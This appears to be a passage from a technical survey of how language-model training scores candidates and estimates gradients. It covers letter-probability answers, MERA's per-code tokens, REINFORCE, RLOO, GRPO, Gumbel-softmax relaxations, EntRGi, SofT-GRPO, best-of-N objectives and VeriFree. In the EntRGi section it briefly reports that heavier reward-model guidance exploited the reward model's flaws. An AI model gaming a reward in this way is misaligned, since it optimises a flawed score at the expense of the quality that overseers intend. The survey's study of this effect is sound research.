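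These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a small change to the procedure removes much of the problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) start the model's response with a fixed phrase that ends in "my answer is:", so that the natural next token is a letter. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this raised the share of questions for which a valid letter was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary from 9.5% to 99.3%.

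The accuracy of the letter comparison rose much less, from 63.1% to 68.4%. So even when a letter was the top token only 9.5% of the time, comparing the low probabilities of the four letters still identified the right answer in most cases. This supports the idea that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rank candidates usefully, at least when the options appear in the prompt. The phrase also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. But its effect varied, and for Phi-4, valid letters became the top token for only 41.2% of MMLU questions.

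Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report close agreement between the highest-ranked letter and the written one under similar conditions. They asked for a single letter, started the response with "Answer:", recorded the next-token logits and then let the model continue greedily. Across 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two letters matched in at least 98.5% of cases, with two exceptions. The original Mistral wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the four-option sets, and the original Qwen2.5 also sometimes wrote no letter on one set. Answers such as "A is incorrect, the answer is C" made up at most 0.2% of the responses to a single question.

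Two measures that agree on individual answers may still disagree on smaller effects. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) compares experimental conditions using both letter probabilities and written answers. The two measures agreed on the direction of all six content contrasts but differed on four of the six location contrasts.

For responses that begin with reasoning, the first token can be a very weak predictor of the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forces models to start with each of their 20 most probable tokens and checks the final answers. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on one token, but the other 19 led to correct answers almost as often. The choice mattered more in one base model, where accuracy fell from 70.0% for the most probable token to 55.3% for the twentieth.

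The high agreement that Yao and colleagues found therefore applies only to a one-token answer at the point where the model is about to give it. Averages and sums over the tokens of longer candidates remain approximations, even when the response starts in the right place.

### Gradients of the estimates

The gradient can pass through all of these estimates. However, Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, recall and running time but not the quality of the gradients, and a score that ranks candidates fairly well can still train the model badly.

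For example, the two candidates about the dog have equal scores under the average for every setting of the parameters. A loss based on the difference between their scores therefore has a gradient of zero, even though the estimate is differentiable. DPO with exact scores would raise the probability of "dog" as the first word and lower that of "man". It would also adjust the probabilities of later words given the words before them.

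When the candidates contain different words, the gradient is no longer zero, but it may still change the wrong logits. If people prefer "dog bites man" to "cats sleep", training on the average raises the first-step logits of "dog", "bites" and "man", so the model becomes more likely to open a response with "bites". Under exact scoring, training raises the logit of "bites" after "dog" and of "man" after "dog bites", where those words occur in the preferred response.

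One could measure the error by comparing the gradient of each estimate with the exact gradient on the same pool, or by training models that differ only in the score they use. Small pools, such as those in multiple-choice sets, would keep the compute needed for the exact gradient low enough to do this.

### One token per diagnosis

The approximation is unnecessary if every candidate is a single token. *Memorize and Rank* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with medical codes. Its model, MERA, predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from the codes recorded at earlier visits. The paper adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each of the more than 13,000 codes in ICD-9, an older version of the ICD diagnosis system.

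A new token has no meaning to the model at first, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions that ask for the definition of a code, the code for a definition, or the disease group of a code. After this, Llama 2 7B gave the right code for 99.9% of definitions, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4 without any fine-tuning.

Each code is now a single token, so one pass over the patient's history gives the exact first-step probability of every code. This is the probability that the code comes next in the output. A visit usually has several diagnoses in no meaningful order, and MERA's training data contain them in several shuffled orders. An ideal next-token model that knew a visit's ten diagnoses would therefore give each one a first-step probability of 0.1, even though all ten are certain to appear. For later steps, training adds some of the correct diagnoses to the input and computes the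 probabilities of the rest given those.

MERA trains on these probabilities with a contrastive loss, the negative logarithm of the positives' share of the pool. What is new is that it computes the loss for several pools at once. ICD-9 is a tree, in which broad chapters contain narrower disease groups and finally individual codes. For every group g that contains a correct diagnosis, the loss is

loss(g) = −log ( Σ_correct codes in g P(c) / Σ_all codes in g P(c) )

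and the total adds up these terms over all levels of the tree, starting with the complete set of codes.

Suppose there are only four codes, the correct diagnosis is type 1 diabetes, and the two diabetes codes form a group. The table uses invented probabilities to show the size of each term's gradient with respect to the logits.

| Code | Probability | Push from all codes | Push from the diabetes group | Total |
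|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes (correct) | 0.2 | +0.800 | +0.333 | +1.133 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.1 | −0.100 | −0.333 | −0.433 |
| Heart failure | 0.3 | −0.300 | 0 | −0.300 |
| Asthma | 0.4 | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |

Type 2 diabetes has the lowest probability of the three wrong codes, but the loss pushes it down the most. The loss concentrates on the distinction between similar diseases, which would get no special weight if all codes were in a single pool.

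A contrastive loss over a single pool can neglect some of a patient's diagnoses. The narrower groups reduce this problem because diagnoses in different groups get separate loss terms. The training examples in which some diagnoses are already known also reduce it, because only the remaining diagnoses count as correct.

A second loss controls how many diagnoses the model returns. It uses an end-of-visit token as a threshold and trains the model to score correct codes above it and wrong codes below it. The paper's formula takes the logarithm of a quantity that is zero whenever a code is on the correct side of the threshold. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the program presumably uses a different form.

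On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, MERA with Llama 2 7B found 47.5% of the correct diagnoses in its top 20 predictions, and a version based on BioMistral, a medical language model, found 49.0%. The best earlier system, which combines patient records with a graph of medical knowledge, found 41.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 to write the codes as text found 23.6%.

The researchers also varied the loss and the method of output separately. These figures for Llama 2 7B follow from the differences they report:

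| Training loss | Output | Recall in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Decoding | 30.2% |
| Next-token loss | Ranking by first-step probability | 34.2% |
| MERA's losses | Ranking by first-step probability | 44.3% |
| MERA's losses | Decoding | 47.5% |

Replacing the next-token loss with MERA's losses while keeping the first-step ranking added about 10 points. With the next-token loss, ranking beat decoding by 4 points, probably because the codes have an arbitrary order, which makes them hard to predict one after another. With MERA's losses, decoding beat ranking by 3 points, since each new diagnosis could then take account of those already written.

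Removing the contrastive loss lowered recall by 10.3 points, the largest drop from removing any one component. Of its levels, the comparison over all codes mattered most (8.4 points), followed by the narrowest groups (6.8) and the chapters (4.1). Removing the threshold loss lowered recall by 2.6 points.

These experiments show that a loss on first-step probabilities can train a model well when the probabilities are exact. They do not test the average or the sum as training scores, because MERA has no multi-token candidates. The method also requires a fixed pool known before training, and every code needs its own trained token. This is practical even for large pools. On MIMIC-IV records with 68,000 ICD-10 codes, MERA reached a recall of 40.4%, compared with 13.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method would not work for free-form replies, because they have no fixed list.

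## Estimating gradients when the choice stays discrete

Free-form replies do not come from a fixed list, so a program cannot give each one its own token or add up the rewards of all possible replies. Instead, the model writes a few replies by choosing discrete tokens one at a time, and the program uses them to estimate the gradient of the average reward. A score-function estimator does this without differentiating the choices. A relaxation replaces each choice with a smooth mixture that a gradient can pass through.

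### The score-function estimator

The average reward is Σ_i p_i R_i, where p_i is the probability of drawing response i and R_i is its reward. Its gradient, Σ_i R_i ∇p_i, is a sum over every possible response. To estimate it from samples, it helps to use the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p_i = ∇p_i / p_i:

∇(average reward) = Σ_i p_i R_i ∇log p_i

The right-hand side is an average over random draws, so a program can estimate it by drawing one response and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. Ronald Williams named this method REINFORCE in 1992. With free text, log p_i is the sequence log-probability, and the reward is only a multiplier.

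In the three-candidate example, the program draws a candidate with probability equal to its share of the pool, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for the others. The table gives the estimated derivatives with respect to the three scores after each possible draw.

| Candidate drawn | Probability | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.574 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.348 | −0.574 | +0.652 | −0.078 |
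| C | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.200 | +0.227 | −0.027 |

The averages equal the exact expected-reward derivatives for the pool, but a single estimate is never close to them. For B's score, the estimate is either 0.652 or 0, with an average of 0.227 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Averaging independent samples divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number, so it takes about 187 samples to reduce it to a tenth of the average.

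The noise grows relative to the average as the rewarded response becomes rarer. If the response has probability q, the standard deviation of the estimate is √((1 − q)/q) times its average. This factor is 1.4 for B and about 10 for a response with a probability of 1%, where on average 99 out of 100 samples give an estimate of zero.

### Baselines and groups

The program can avoid most of this noise by subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward before multiplying. This doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because the subtracted term averages to b Σ_i p_i ∇log p_i = b Σ_i ∇p_i. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients cancel.

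With b = 0.348, the expected reward in the example, drawing B gives an estimate of 0.425 for B's derivative, and drawing A or C gives 0.121. The average is still 0.227, but the standard deviation falls from 0.31 to 0.14. Draws of A and C are now informative too. Both earn less than the average reward, so an update after drawing either one lowers its score relative to B's. A single constant baseline generally cannot remove the noise for every parameter. In this example, a baseline of 0.652 would remove all the noise in B's derivative, but A's derivative would still have a standard deviation of 0.17.

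In practice the expected reward is unknown and differs between prompts. Chow and colleagues mention that one could train a second network to predict it. Group methods avoid the second network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each response. If one of four responses is right, its adjusted reward is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong response gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.333. The estimate remains unbiased because a response's baseline does not depend on that response.

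With two responses, one right and one wrong, RLOO raises the log-probability of the right one and lowers that of the wrong one with equal weight. The first DPO update on the same pair has the same direction. The standard deviations below, for B's derivative in the example, show how group size affects the noise.

| Responses sampled | No baseline | RLOO | Baseline of 0.348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.249 | 0.102 |
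| 4 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.051 |

With only two responses, RLOO is noisier than an estimator with no baseline, because a baseline estimated from a single other response is very noisy. With eight responses, RLOO removes most of the avoidable noise.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is now the most representative method for training models on answers that a program can check, according to Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Including an answer's own reward in the average only scales the gradient estimate by (G − 1)/G, for a group of size G. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts. For a large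 group and a right-or-wrong reward, the result is the gradient of the success probability q, divided by √(q(1 − q)), so a prompt with a 1% success rate gets about five times the weight of one with a 50% rate. The average update is therefore no longer the gradient of average accuracy over prompts.

The formula that Zheng and colleagues give for GRPO differs from the plain estimator in two more ways. It averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response with the same adjusted reward. It also allows several gradient steps on the same responses by multiplying the adjusted reward by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, the formula clips it and the token's gradient from the reward becomes zero. This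 keeps the updates small but adds some bias. The objective also includes a KL penalty towards a reference model.

RLOO and GRPO count each sampled response once, so they avoid the bias that the softmax weights cause in minimum risk training. But as in minimum risk training, the rewards contribute no gradient when every sampled response to a prompt earns the same reward.

### Gumbel-softmax

A relaxation starts by separating the randomness of a draw from the probabilities. For each candidate, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise ε = −log(−log u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the candidate's log-probability, then selects the candidate with the largest sum (the argmax). This procedure, called the Gumbel-max trick, picks each candidate with exactly its original probability.

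The argmax still blocks the gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax:

y_i = exp((log p_i + ε_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + ε_j)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise is then 0.09, 1.03 and 0.37, and the totals are −0.47, −0.02 and −2.19, so the argmax would pick B. The table shows the weights that replace this pick.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Derivative of B's weight with respect to B's score |
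|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.569 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.702 | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.12 |

With the noise held fixed, the weights are a smooth function of the scores, so backpropagation works. Lowering the temperature τ brings the weights closer to a discrete choice, which reduces the bias from using a mixture but increases the variance of the gradient estimate. At a low temperature, the derivative is close to zero for most draws and very large for the few in which two candidates nearly tie. Its maximum is 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and 25 at 0.01.

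The rest of the calculation must also accept a mixture. Nobody can judge a reply that is 57% B and 37% A, but a neural network that reads tokens can accept a mixture of them, because it first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and vectors can be averaged. Relaxations for language models therefore usually mix token embeddings.

### Soft embeddings and the straight-through estimator

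The simplest mixture is a soft embedding, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. It needs no noise. A reward model can take it as input in place of a token and return a gradient.

A small example shows the bias. Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large", with one-number embeddings +1 and −1, and the reward is the square of the embedding. Both words get a reward of 1, so the choice does not affect the reward and the true gradient is zero. If "big" has a probability of 0.9, the soft embedding is 0.8 and its reward is 0.64. The derivative of this reward with respect to the probability of "big" is 3.2, so training would make the model more certain of "big" only because mixtures get a lower reward than either word.

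In the forward pass, the straight-through estimator gives the reward model the embedding of a sampled token, so the score is correct for that token. In the backward pass, it treats that input as if it were the soft embedding and passes the gradient to all the probabilities. In the example, this gives +4 when the model draws "big" and −4 when it draws "large", with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The estimate is biased because it uses the reward's slope at the sampled word to predict the effect of switching words. The bias happens to equal that of the soft embedding because the reward is quadratic, and the sampling adds noise. The score-function estimator with a baseline of 1 would give exactly zero on every draw.

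Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, prefer soft embeddings for image generators that produce all the tokens of an image in one step. They prove that the resulting error in the objective is at most half the variance of the embeddings times a constant that limits how fast the objective's slope can change. In the example, the error equals this bound, 0.36. The variance shrinks as the model concentrates its probability on one token, as one-step image generators do. For the straight-through estimator with Gumbel-softmax, they derive a bias that depends on the distance between the hard and soft embeddings, and they state that this bias does not vanish at low temperatures.

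These two results are hard to compare because one bounds the error in the objective's value and the other bounds the error in its gradient. If "big" had a probability of 0.99, the error in the reward would be only 0.04, but the derivative with respect to the probability would be 3.92 instead of zero. An ablation on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, is more persuasive. Soft embeddings gave better image quality than the straight-through version throughout 50,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the reward alone could produce over-saturated images, so they kept the original training loss as well.

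### Reward models that read mixed embeddings

A reward model is trained only on real tokens, so its output for a mixture of token embeddings may mean little. Tejaswi and colleagues separate two errors that arise when such a model guides a diffusion language model. The vocabulary error is the distance from the input to the nearest real token embedding. The approximation error is the distance from the input to the soft embedding that carries the gradient. Using the soft embedding itself as input removes the approximation error, but the vocabulary error can be large. Straight-through inputs are real token embeddings, so they have only the approximation error, which can also be large. Both errors grow as the diffusion model becomes less certain.

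Their method, EntRGi, chooses a point between the two for each position:

input = (1 − w) × soft embedding + w × sampled token embedding

The weight w is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position, divided by the largest possible entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The input is therefore mostly hard where the model is uncertain and nearly soft where it is confident. A nearly soft input is safe there because the soft embedding is already close to a real token's embedding. In the example with "big" and "large", w is 0.47, which cuts the standard deviation from 2.4 to 1.1 without changing the average of 3.2.

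This method's approximation error is w times that of the straight-through method, but its vocabulary error rises from zero to a positive value at intermediate entropies. Tejaswi and colleagues' claim of a strict improvement at every entropy level is therefore true only of the approximation error, and their argument assumes that the reward model stays reliable near real tokens.

In the main test, Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, generated four responses to each prompt. At every denoising step, gradients from a reward model adjusted the logits. The table gives the reward of the best of the four responses at sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7.

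| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no guidance | 0.18 / 2.99 | 0.00 / 1.65 | 3.05 / 5.11 |
| Soft embeddings | 2.19 / 3.95 | 0.68 / 2.30 | 3.33 / 5.45 |
| Straight-through | 2.95 / 3.62 | 1.67 / 1.87 | 4.72 / 5.11 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 / 3.91 | 1.73 / 2.44 | 4.90 / 5.70 |

Straight-through inputs did better than soft embeddings at the low temperature and worse at the high one. In every column, EntRGi was ahead of the better of the two or close to it, which may be its main practical advantage. At the high temperature, its lead over soft embeddings was small, and on Reward-Bench-2 it was slightly behind them.

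The same reward model guided the writing and scored the results, which favours every guided method. A separate judge model ranked EntRGi first at the higher temperature too, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 points over the other guided methods, which scored around 4. Guidance also did not always raise the average reward. On RM-Bench at the low temperature, the four responses averaged 3.02 without guidance and 2.75 with EntRGi. With more than four gradient steps per denoising step, the judge's scores fell sharply, a sign that guidance was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

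Tejaswi and colleagues then used guided responses as training data. The program generates responses with guidance and raises their estimated log-probability, so no gradient has to pass from the reward to the model's parameters. After the same number of steps, this gave a reward up to 0.90 points higher than a version of GRPO for diffusion models, a relative gain of up to 70%. However, guidance requires backpropagation through the reward model, and training converged faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

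The method also depends on the diffusion model and the reward model having matching vocabularies. LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the tests, shares only 45% to 55% of its tokens with the reward models, and the remaining tokens receive no gradient. The largest training gain with LLaDA was 0.52 points.

Diffusion models have a further advantage for relaxations because they predict many positions at once. A left-to-right model would have to feed each mixture back as input to the next step, and backpropagation would have to run through all the steps in sequence.

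### Reasoning in mixtures of tokens

Some reasoning methods feed mixtures of token embeddings back into the model. In soft thinking, the intermediate reasoning consists of weighted averages of these embeddings, and only the final answer consists of ordinary tokens. A mixture is meant to keep several continuations open. Without added noise, the reasoning is deterministic, so every sample in a group would contain the same reasoning, leaving little to compare.

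SofT-GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, adds Gumbel noise and mixes the embeddings with Gumbel-softmax weights at a temperature of 0.1. It does not backpropagate through the mixtures, because the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which has no derivative. Instead, it treats the noisy log-probabilities as the random choice and uses a score-function estimator for them. For a token with noise ε, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the token's log-probability is 1 − exp(−ε). For A, B and C in the example, this is 0.08, 0.64 and 0.31. When a response has an above-average reward, the update therefore raises the log-probabilities of all the tokens that had positive noise, whereas ordinary GRPO adjusts the log-probability of one chosen token per step.

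C gets a push of 0.31 even though its weight in the mixture is nearly zero at a temperature of 0.1. Noise on a token that doesn't affect the answer is unrelated to the reward, so such pushes cancel on average, but they add variance. The method limits the variance by keeping only the five most probable tokens at each step.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

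| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SofT-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32.60 | 32.83 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

SofT-GRPO improves single-attempt accuracy by a negligible 0.13 points on average. It improves pass@32 by an average of 2.19 points, but this gain depends on few problems. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and for the smallest model, three AIME problems account for 2.0 of the 2.8 points gained. For Llama, applying soft thinking to the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave a pass@32 of 57.28, slightly above SofT-GRPO's.

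The type and amount of noise mattered more. For the smallest model, replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Raising the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to mixtures being too far from real token embeddings. If they are right, mixed inputs cause the same problem for language models as for reward models.

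### The distribution of best-of-N responses

Best-of-N is the clearest case of an output picked from complete responses: the model finishes N texts, and a verifier keeps one. Its effect on the output has an exact formula if no two responses have the same score. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give it as

p_BoN(y) = N p(y) F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is the probability that a fresh response from the model scores no higher than y. The program returns y if y is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all score lower. With N = 8, a response that scores at the very top becomes 8 times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile 3.83 times, and one at the median only 0.06 times.

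This distribution has the same form as the optimal model in the derivation of DPO, with the original model as the reference, log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Sampling more responses therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty for departing from the reference. The KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with N. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 2.5 for N = 32.

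Chow and colleagues use an approximation that is easier to differentiate:

p_BoN(y) ∝ p(y) exp(λ_N Q(y))

Q(y) is the win rate, the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh response. A one-dimensional search finds λ_N, which grows roughly in proportion to N. For example, λ = 8 gives factors of 8.0 at the top, 3.6 at the 90th percentile and 0.15 at the median. The approximation is therefore good for the responses that best-of-8 usually returns and poor for those it rarely returns.

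### Gradients for best-of-N

The approximation removes the argmax, but the win rate still depends on the model's parameters because the competing responses come from the same model. A score-function estimator handles this dependence by sampling competitors and multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by the outcome of its comparison with y.

Chow and colleagues apply this first to expert responses, such as worked solutions. The goal is to raise the probability that best-of-N returns the expert response. The gradient has the form of a contrast:

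average of ∇f(expert response) − average of ∇f(best-of-N response)

∇f(y) = ∇log p(y) + λ_N × average of [σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ∇log p(y′)]

Here r is the verifier's score, y′ is a fresh response, and the logistic function σ replaces a hard win or loss. If the expert response and the best-of-N response have equal scores, the λ_N terms cancel, and the update only makes the expert response more likely and the best-of-N response less likely. If the expert response scores higher, the λ_N terms also make fresh responses with scores between the two more likely.

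For reinforcement learning with a separate reward R, such as correctness, the gradient is

average of [(R(y) − b) ∇log p(y)] − λ_N × average of [(R(y) − b) 1{r(y′) > r(y)} ∇log p(y′)]

where best-of-N returns y and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the verifier ranks y′ above y. When the returned response earns more than the baseline b, the second term lowers the probability of competitors that would have displaced it. When the verifier has picked a bad response, the same term raises the probability of competitors that would have beaten it. The model thus adapts to the verifier's mistakes. The weakness is cost: each sample of y requires N responses, and Chow and colleagues describe the general version as rather sample-inefficient when N is large.

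The gradient is simpler when answers are right or wrong and the verifier always knows which. The success rate is then 1 − p^N, where p is the failure rate of a single response, and its derivative with respect to single-response accuracy, N p^(N−1), is the weight each prompt should get. With N = 8:

| Failure rate p | Best-of-8 success | Weight N p^(N−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 3.83 |
| 0.74 | 91.0% | 0.97 |
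| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.06 |

Prompts that the model fails more than about 74% of the time get more weight than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A prompt it solves half the time gets very little weight, because best-of-8 already solves it almost every time.

A program can estimate this gradient using only right answers. It multiplies the gradient of each returned right answer's log-probability by N p^(N−1)(1 − p)/(1 − p^N), which is 0.67 at p = 0.9. The selection has already made right answers 5.70 times as likely, so the combined factor is 5.70 × 0.67 = 3.83.

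The paper also has a version that uses wrong answers. At p = 0.9 and N = 8, its weights are 6.7 for a right answer and 72 for a wrong one, and the printed formula adds both terms. The sum is correct on average because the gradients over right and wrong answers are equal and opposite. The two terms contribute 38.3 and −34.4 times the gradient of single-response accuracy, which leaves 3.83. But the estimate is noisy because it is a small difference between two large terms. The paper's explanation describes pushing probability away from wrong answers, which would require a minus sign. With that sign, the update would still favour right answers but would no longer be the gradient of 1 − p^N.

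### Results of training for best-of-N

Chow and colleagues tested these methods on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning using a learned verifier raised best-of-32 accuracy with that verifier from 26.8% to 30.8%. It raised accuracy on a single response by as much, from 22% to 26%, so most of the improvement may come from better individual responses rather than a better set of 32.

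Pass@32, which is best-of-32 with a perfect verifier, gives clearer evidence of more useful variety. It rose from 60.0% to 67.0% when training used correctness to select responses, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the version that uses only right answers raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, a gain of nine problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

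The verifier used in training had to match the one used in evaluation. Training with the learned verifier did not significantly improve pass@32, and training with correctness as the verifier improved best-of-32 accuracy much less than training with the learned verifier did. The learned verifier also severely limited accuracy. Before training, at least one of 32 responses was right for 60.0% of problems, but the verifier picked a right one for only 26.8%. At higher sampling temperatures, drawing more responses reduced accuracy because it gave the verifier more bad responses to choose by mistake.

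Later experiments support the concern that ordinary training narrows the range of answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 25.8% to 32.6% but lowered pass@32 from 56.3% to 55.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, while the 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed on either measure. Dai and Du describe a training-free method by Karan and Du that samples complete responses in proportion to a power of their probability by repeatedly rewriting them. On the domain GRPO was trained on, this method matched GRPO's accuracy with one response and exceeded it with several. These findings strengthen the case for including the number of attempts in the objective, but they do not test the best-of-N gradients.

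### Comparing the methods

| Method | Bias | Variance | Main cost | What must be differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, one sample | None | High, especially for rare successes | One response | Log-probability of the response |
| RLOO | None | Lower with about four or more responses | A group of responses | Log-probability of the response |
| GRPO | Changes the weights of prompts and tokens, and clips updates | Lower, as with RLOO | A group of responses | Log-probability of the response |
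| Soft embeddings | Reward model reads mixtures | No sampling noise from the relaxation | Backpropagation through the reward model | Token probabilities and reward model |
| Gumbel-softmax | Falls with the temperature | Rises as the temperature falls | Backpropagation through whatever reads the mixture | Token probabilities and whatever reads the mixture |
| Straight-through | Uses the slope at one token to predict changes of token | Sampling noise | Backpropagation through the reward model | Token probabilities and reward model |
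| Best-of-N training | None for right-or-wrong rewards with a perfect verifier and known p; otherwise from approximating the distribution | High when successes are rare | N responses per selected response | Log-probability of the response |

Score-function methods are the natural choice for left-to-right models with rewards from checked answers, because the checker has no derivative and these methods don't require one. Relaxations are attractive when the reward is a neural network that takes the same tokens as input. The network's gradient gives a separate direction of improvement for each position, which probably explains the faster progress per training step in the diffusion experiments. But the gradient is useful only where the reward model's output is reliable.

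Score-function methods get no gradient from a right-or-wrong reward when every sampled response is wrong, however large the group. A graded reward, such as the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer, can still differ between those responses.

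## Scoring a reference answer after sampled reasoning

If the training data include the correct answer to a problem, a program can keep the model's sampled reasoning, replace the model's answer with the correct one, and use teacher forcing to compute the probability of the correct answer at that point. The program can then use this probability to distinguish between wrong responses, such as one with a slip in its last line and one that misreads the question.

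The sampled reasoning z still comes from hundreds of discrete token choices. But the reference answer a* is a given text, like the two responses in a DPO pair, so its log-probability given the question x and the reasoning, log p(a* | x, z), is exact and differentiable.

The method needs no verifier, which makes it attractive outside mathematics and programming, in fields such as law and medicine where no simple rule can decide whether a free-form answer agrees with the reference. A second language model can act as the verifier, but it takes up memory during training and may reward answers that only look right. Scoring the reference answer takes one extra pass without decoding, which accounts for about 5% of the training time according to *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025).

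Changing the answer may change how a tokeniser splits the characters where the reasoning and answer meet, so the joined text can contain tokens that the model did not choose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid this by ending z just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer. Training was unstable when they split the text after the complete tag.

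### The two-part gradient

Let the reward for a chain of reasoning be the log-probability of the reference answer after it. The average reward is

J = Σ_z p(z | x) log p(a* | x, z)

The parameters affect both factors, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_z log p(a* | x, z) ∇p(z | x) + Σ_z p(z | x) ∇log p(a* | x, z)

Rewriting the first sum as in the score-function estimator gives an average that a program can estimate from samples:

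∇J = average over z of [log p(a* | x, z) ∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a* | x, z)]

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first part as a score-function term and the second as similar to supervised fine-tuning. The first makes a chain of reasoning z more likely if the reference answer a* is probable after it. The second trains the model to write a* after z.

The discrete choice is a problem only for the first part, because no gradient passes from the answer back through the tokens of z. The second part is ordinary backpropagation with the sampled z treated as fixed text, so it can improve the answer that follows z but gives no direct signal about how to improve z itself.

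### Replacing the sampled answer with its probability

Zhou and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward and call the method VeriFree. The average of p(a* | x, z) over the model's reasoning is the probability that the model ends up writing exactly a*. This equals the average reward in ordinary reinforcement learning if the checker gives 1 for exactly that text and 0 for anything else. The gradient is

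average over z of p(a* | x, z) [∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a* | x, z)]

so the answer's probability now weights both parts.

VeriFree's estimate has lower variance than one obtained by checking a sampled answer. With a checker, the estimate depends on two random draws, the reasoning and then the answer. VeriFree replaces the second draw with its exact average. By the law of total variance, the variance of the checked estimate is the variance from the reasoning plus the average variance from the answer. VeriFree removes the second term, which is never negative, so its variance cannot be higher.

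Suppose the model writes one of two chains of reasoning. It writes a sound chain with probability 0.4, after which the correct answer has probability 0.9, and a flawed chain with probability 0.6, after which the correct answer has probability 0.1. The overall success rate is 0.42. Its derivative with respect to the logit of the sound chain is 0.192, and the table gives the standard deviation of a single estimate of this derivative.

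| Reward | No baseline | Baseline of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sampled answer | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Without a baseline, scoring the reference answer directly instead of sampling an answer reduces the variance only slightly, because most of it comes from the sampled reasoning. Once a baseline has removed much of that variance, direct scoring halves what remains. Tang and colleagues prove that direct scoring also cannot increase the variance when both estimators use a leave-one-out baseline, as in RLOO. When Zhou and colleagues removed this baseline from VeriFree, final accuracy fell by more than 3 points.

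The argument assumes one correct string and a checker that requires an exact match. If the checker also accepts "1.6" for "8/5", the two methods have different objectives, and the theorem no longer compares two estimates of the same gradient. Zhou and colleagues kept only training answers of fewer than seven tokens, which leaves fewer other ways to write each answer.

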